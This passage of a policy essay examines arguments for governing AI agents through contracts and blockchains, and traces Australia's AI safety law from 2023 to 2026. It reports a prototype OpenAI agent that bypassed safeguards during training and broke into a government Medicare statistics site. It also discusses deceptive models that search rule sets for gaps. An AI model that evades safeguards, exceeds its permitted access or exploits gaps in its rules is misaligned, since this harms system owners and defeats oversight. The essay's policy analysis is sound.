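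People can also be opportunistic through a machine. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe developers, platforms and advertisers as "shadow principals" whose aims an agent may serve alongside those of its user. The office's purchasing agent might favour an approved supplier that pays the agent's developer a commission, and every payment would satisfy the contract. Davidson compares machines to a vending machine, which makes no choices because people made them all beforehand. Even if that is right and the developer is the opportunistic one rather than the agent, the office still bears the cost.

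Potts and his co-authors could best reply that they wrote "reduce", not "abolish". Monitoring a model can be far cheaper than monitoring a person. A developer can run the same test on a model thousands of times with the facts slightly changed, which no employer can do with a dishonest clerk. For routine work that someone can check, the total cost of delegation may well fall even if models sometimes deceive. Potts, an author of both papers, could add that a deceptive model strengthens the case for binding contracts.

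But restraining a deceptive model takes a much better contract than restraining one that makes random mistakes. Suppose one in every thousand harmful actions would slip through a gap in the rules. A model that errs at random would get a harmful action through about once in a thousand harmful mistakes, while a model that looks for the gap may find it on the first day. Searching is also cheap, according to research quoted by a reader commenting on Schneier's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025), in which an agent scanned a contract for vulnerabilities at an average cost of $1.22. Defenders can run the same scan before they deploy the contract, which helps, but if they miss a gap, they may be unable to repair it afterwards.

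*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* takes the institutional argument further. It proposes separate bodies to write an agent's rules, carry out its tasks and check the results before anything irreversible happens, rather than better alignment of individual models. Its author's foundation promotes a token for this system, so he has an interest in the conclusion. An independent check could catch the wrong toner, which a spending limit cannot. But the checker would need to know about printers, and if it is another AI model, its alignment matters too.

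### Who governs the code

Berg, Davidson and Potts prefer blockchains to regulators because they want to limit discretion, so it matters who can change a blockchain's rules. Many projects decide rule changes by vote, and people who hold more tokens get more votes. Low turnout gives large holders even more power, because they need fewer tokens to win.

Xia and colleagues refer to the risk of takeovers on networks such as Steem, where token holders elect the operators who maintain the ledger. Steem was taken over in 2020, after Justin Sun, the founder of the rival network TRON, bought the company behind it. Large exchanges voted with their customers' tokens to help install operators friendly to him. Many users left and started a new blockchain, Hive. That freedom to leave does not help a person harmed by an AI agent, although defenders of decentralised systems can fairly point out that nobody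 can leave a national regulator so easily.

People also exercise discretion over blockchains that work well. After the DAO hack in 2016, most of the Ethereum community adopted a software change that returned the stolen funds, while a minority who thought the code should stand kept using the old ledger. The majority's decision was probably sensible, but it was a collective judgment, with no settled procedure for appeal, about a system people valued because code was supposed to determine the outcome.

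The technology for binding AI agents is even newer. Xia and colleagues found that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents had been finalized. Drafts are often in use already, so the count is a better measure of how settled the rules are than of how many people rely on them.

Some economists in Hayek's own tradition doubt that rules which emerge from below are reliably good. Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison (2025), in *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI*, accept that AI has benefited from decentralised experiment. But they warn that AI can also strengthen "perverse" emergent orders, including conspiracy networks and violent militias, by making persuasive material cheaper and spreading it further. A militia can solve Potts's problems of identity, monitoring and punishment very well, and its success at cooperation makes it dangerous to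 everyone else.

Wood and colleagues favour soft law (standards without legal force) and private governance within a federal structure, rather than having a central authority license AI. Their position is close to Allen's hope for competition between states. Ilyushina, who co-wrote the agency-cost paper, warned in comments published by RMIT University in January 2024 that over-regulation might drive businesses overseas, but that too little regulation could lead to market failure and cybercrime. Voluntary standards can restrain a company that wants customers to trust it, but they give a criminal group no reason to stop, and the harm may already have happened by the time a court can apply existing law to the group's members.

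## How does the argument fare in Australia's debate over AI safety law?

Between 2023 and 2026 Australia's federal government proposed binding rules for AI, dropped them, and then proposed different ones with a regulator to enforce them. Arguments much like Allen's prevailed in the middle of that period, but mostly other people made them. Allen and Berg made a submission to the Senate's 2024 inquiry, and Allen also published an essay. There are no known comments by Potts or Davidson on any stage of the debate, or by Allen or Berg on the events of 2026.

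### How the guardrails came and went

The Australian Government consulted on its discussion paper *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* from June to August 2023. The Gradient Institute, which researches responsible AI, complained that the paper overlooked new dangers to public safety from the most capable models. In its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, issued in January 2024, the government said it would consider mandatory guardrails (binding duties for high-risk AI) and work with industry on a voluntary standard in the meantime. According to the Australian Academy of Science's *Is the Australian science system prepared for AI?*, the response focused on settings where harm could be "substantial and irreversible".

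The economist Ilyushina, who wrote with Potts on agency costs, told RMIT that month that the government's delay was "unacceptable" and that Australia had lost a chance to become known as an AI-friendly economy with robust laws. Ilyushina warned against both over-regulation and too little regulation, and suggested that Australia could lose more jobs to businesses moving overseas than to AI itself. Eight months earlier, Ilyushina had called stringent rules premature. The two views are compatible if the complaint about delay was about uncertainty, since a business can plan around a mild rule more easily than around an unfinished consultation. Still, Ilyushina treats law as something a market needs to grow, which gives it a larger role than Allen does.

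The most influential case for waiting came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. Its *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024) recommends that governments start with how people actually use a technology, ask whether that use is riskier than the alternative, and then check whether existing law covers it. Any new rule should be technology-neutral if possible, meaning that it addresses an outcome regardless of the tool that produced it. For example, European officials had worried that AI could emit inaudible sounds to keep tired truck drivers on the road. Australia already limits driving hours, so an employer who did this would break the law even without a rule about AI.

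The Commission also warned that rules based on "speculated harms" would be too broad and that vested interests could exploit them, which is again a worry about regulatory capture. In *The right approach to AI regulation*, King (2024), one of the commissioners, called regulating the design of models "wrong headed", because one model has many uses. These views are close to Allen's, but that isn't evidence that he influenced them. The Commission limited the scope of its argument, however. It thought existing negligence and consumer law might be adequate where harms are "reversible and compensable", and it excluded artificial general intelligence from the paper.

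The government published its guardrails proposal in September 2024, according to a ministerial release on Scimex. The Menzies Research Centre's *MRC Submission* (2024) compared the plan to banning fast cars because drivers might speed. The analogy is poor because, as the Productivity Commission had pointed out in January, governments set standards for cars before anyone can sell them and also license drivers.

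Allen wrote in his 2024 essay that governments should "err on the side of permissionless innovation" because entrepreneurs and engineers were already building alternatives to state institutions, including digital money and contracts, without waiting for political consensus. The Senate committee was not persuaded, and its final report in November 2024 favoured a single AI Act, as Middleton (2026) recounts in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*. Tony Sheldon, the senator who chaired the committee, has since changed his mind about having a single Act.

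After the 2025 election the government changed direction. The Productivity Commission proposed pausing the guardrails and wanted AI laws only as "a last resort", as the Startup Daily article *Australia expected to abandon dedicated AI laws* reported. A paper from the University of Technology Sydney and the e61 Institute also supported technology-neutral law, but not leaving companies alone. Nicholas Davis, who co-wrote it, said that passivity would bring "the worst of all worlds".

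The National AI Plan of December 2025 contained no mandatory guardrails. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's section on risk from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, builds on existing law and gives a new AI Safety Institute the job of testing models and advising regulators. The government added that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) objected that the courts, on which Allen relies, had heard almost no test cases on AI in crucial areas, including negligence and consumer law, and that victims would struggle to prove who was responsible for what an AI system did.

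### The turn of 2026

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set out a different policy at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. Middleton quotes him saying that Australia could not reopen negotiations after companies had built "whatever they want, wherever they want". He compared AI with social media, where he thought governments had acted a decade late. In *AI in Australia's interests*, released with the speech, he promised legislated standards and a new Office of AI. Most of the detail concerned electricity and water for data centres. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the government still wanted to attract investment in the most advanced AI.

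Albanese did not yet know that on 18 June an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), the agent was a prototype that bypassed safeguards during training. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government in September and apologised for the breach and its slow response.

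On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for companies that offer frontier AI (the most advanced models) in Australia. These companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks and report incidents rapidly, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the AI Safety Institute would assess models independently and that the regulator could penalise companies that refused assessment. A government review had made 18 recommendations, one of which was to consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

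None of this is law yet. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations but plans more consultation. On 20 November, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that the government had not settled the size of the penalties or a timetable for legislation on the regulator. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, expects legislation on the wider standards in early 2027. A September consultation paper on those standards covers data centres of 30 megawatts or more and sets safety conditions for training frontier models. A narrower duty starts sooner, on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act must begin disclosing in their privacy policies when software makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people.

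### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Potts and Allen favour institutional discovery, in which people find out what works by trying it. This assumes that somebody survives a failed trial, notices the failure and can correct it. The assumption usually holds, and experiment is then a good way to learn. The strongest case for precaution concerns failures that nobody could survive, notice or correct.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can release a product now or test it for a year first, during which users would miss out on $40 million in benefits. Testing would cut the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 5%, and the fault would do $100 million of damage for every year it lasted. If the fault is that a chatbot misquotes refund policies, the company would correct it within a year. If the fault lets thieves publish patients' medical records, the damage would last 50 years because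 nobody can make the records secret again.

| Fault | Total damage if it happens | Expected cost of releasing now | Expected cost of testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misquoted refunds | $100m | 10% × 100 = $10m | 5% × 100 + 40 = $45m |
| Published medical records | $5,000m | 10% × 5,000 = $500m | 5% × 5,000 + 40 = $290m |

It is cheaper to release the chatbot and fix it later, but the second product is worth testing first. The only difference between the rows is how long the damage lasts. Suppose that testing lowers the chance of a fault by d, the fault costs L a year for n years, and delay costs C. Testing then pays when

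d × L × n > C.

With these figures, the two sides are equal at eight years. (The sum does not discount future losses, but a discount of 10% a year would not change the answer for the medical records.) A disaster that killed everyone would be the extreme case, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

One reply is that people can easily invent small probabilities. If someone says a fault could cost $1 trillion, the $40 million delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that fault by one in 25,000. Nobody can measure such a small change for a product without precedent, so whoever supplies the number decides the policy. Some scholars treat human extinction as an infinite loss, which would make any chance of it outweigh any finite benefit. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) answer that the benefits might be infinite too, since AI could prevent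 a nuclear war or a pandemic. Nobody could then use the arithmetic to choose a policy. The objection about invented probabilities also applies to people who want an early release, since they can invent low ones, but it is much weaker where a laboratory can test for the danger, as it can with a model's ability to attack computers.

Delay may also cost far more than $40 million, and testing the second product stops being worthwhile once the delay costs more than $250 million. The Productivity Commission gives the example of rural areas short of medical staff, where an AI diagnostic tool should often be compared with no tool at all. A death from a disease the tool would have caught is as irreversible as any harm that testing might prevent.

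Regulators can therefore also make irreversible mistakes. Winter and Bullock think that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution, because it kept a cleaner source of electricity too expensive. They add that regulatory regimes are hard to change once governments have committed to them. This is a serious point against any broad rule, but the two kinds of mistake are not equal, because a parliament can repeal a bad law, even if too late for some people, while extinction is permanent. An expiry date would make mistaken rules easier to undo, since they would lapse unless parliament renewed them.

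### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on preparing to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Their premise is that within ten years AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will not be ready for it.

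They would require developers to publish their safety policies and report sensitive details privately to government, and would later add audits. Employees who disclosed serious risks would get legal protection. Some rules would take effect only after a specified trigger, such as a model passing a test of its hacking ability. Agencies, not statutes, would define which models count as frontier models. To show how a statutory definition can become outdated, Winter and Bullock cite a Californian bill of 2024, which never became law and would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the world's best models.

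This answers the group's objections about knowledge and premature rules fairly well, because officials would gather evidence before deciding and companies could keep releasing products without a licence. The burden could be light. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

It does not answer Allen's objection to compulsory audits, and it makes the problem of state power harder to solve. An agency that can redefine which models it regulates has the kind of discretion Berg, Davidson and Potts wanted to avoid. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the risk and suggest narrow mandates overseen by Congress and the White House, but the secret American licensing of 2026 makes the White House an unconvincing safeguard.

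They also show little concern about spending public money. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the spending "a thousand times over". This is another small probability multiplied by an enormous stake. Davidson and Potts, who criticised economists for treating government action as nearly free, have good grounds to reject this reasoning. Timing is also a problem, because a conditional rule helps only if it is triggered before the harm occurs.

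Australia's 2025 plan had some elements of this approach, notably the institute to test models. But the institute was still recruiting in March 2026, and OpenAI stayed silent for three months, which suggests that Australia lacked an effective duty to report.

### Lessons from the Medicare breach

The breach did little damage, which supports those who would rather wait. The agent reached non-public files, but it obtained no personal details, and the information has since become public. Albanese himself called the direct implications "minor". Australia discovered a weakness without serious harm and is changing its laws, which is roughly how learning from error should work. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reported that the breach exposed gaps in Australia's own cyber defences. A government can close such gaps without a law on AI,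 and AI can help it do so. In October security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and officials took several government sites offline to patch them.

But Australia could learn only when OpenAI told it. Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University, says in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) that the warning went to a generic inbox. Trial and error works only if errors are reported promptly, and companies have obvious reasons to keep quiet about their own. A duty to report incidents would help institutional discovery, and Allen's case against licences and bans gives no reason to oppose it.

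Existing law also did poorly, since it is unclear whether the breach was illegal, according to ABC News, although several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm would close that gap. Like the remedies Allen prefers, it would apply after the event, but it would hold the developer liable for what a model did.

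The breach is hardest to reconcile with Allen's distinction between developing a model and applying it, because the harm occurred during development, before there was a product to misuse. King's advice to start from real-world uses also misses such a case. Arora's proposal to make companies justify an agent's autonomy before deploying it would not have covered this agent either, because it was still in training. His other suggestion, that an agent must stop and report when a system denies it access, would have applied directly if OpenAI had enforced it during training.

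Australia may struggle to impose such a rule on a foreign developer. The planned standards would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in the country, so the government's leverage is access to a fairly small market. King called Australia a "market minnow" and warned that developers might bypass it if it adopted rules of its own. Middleton reports that Albanese is more confident because other countries followed Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Whether developers would stay away probably depends on what the rules require. Few companies would leave a paying market to avoid filing incident reports, but some might well leave if they had to build a separate model for Australia.
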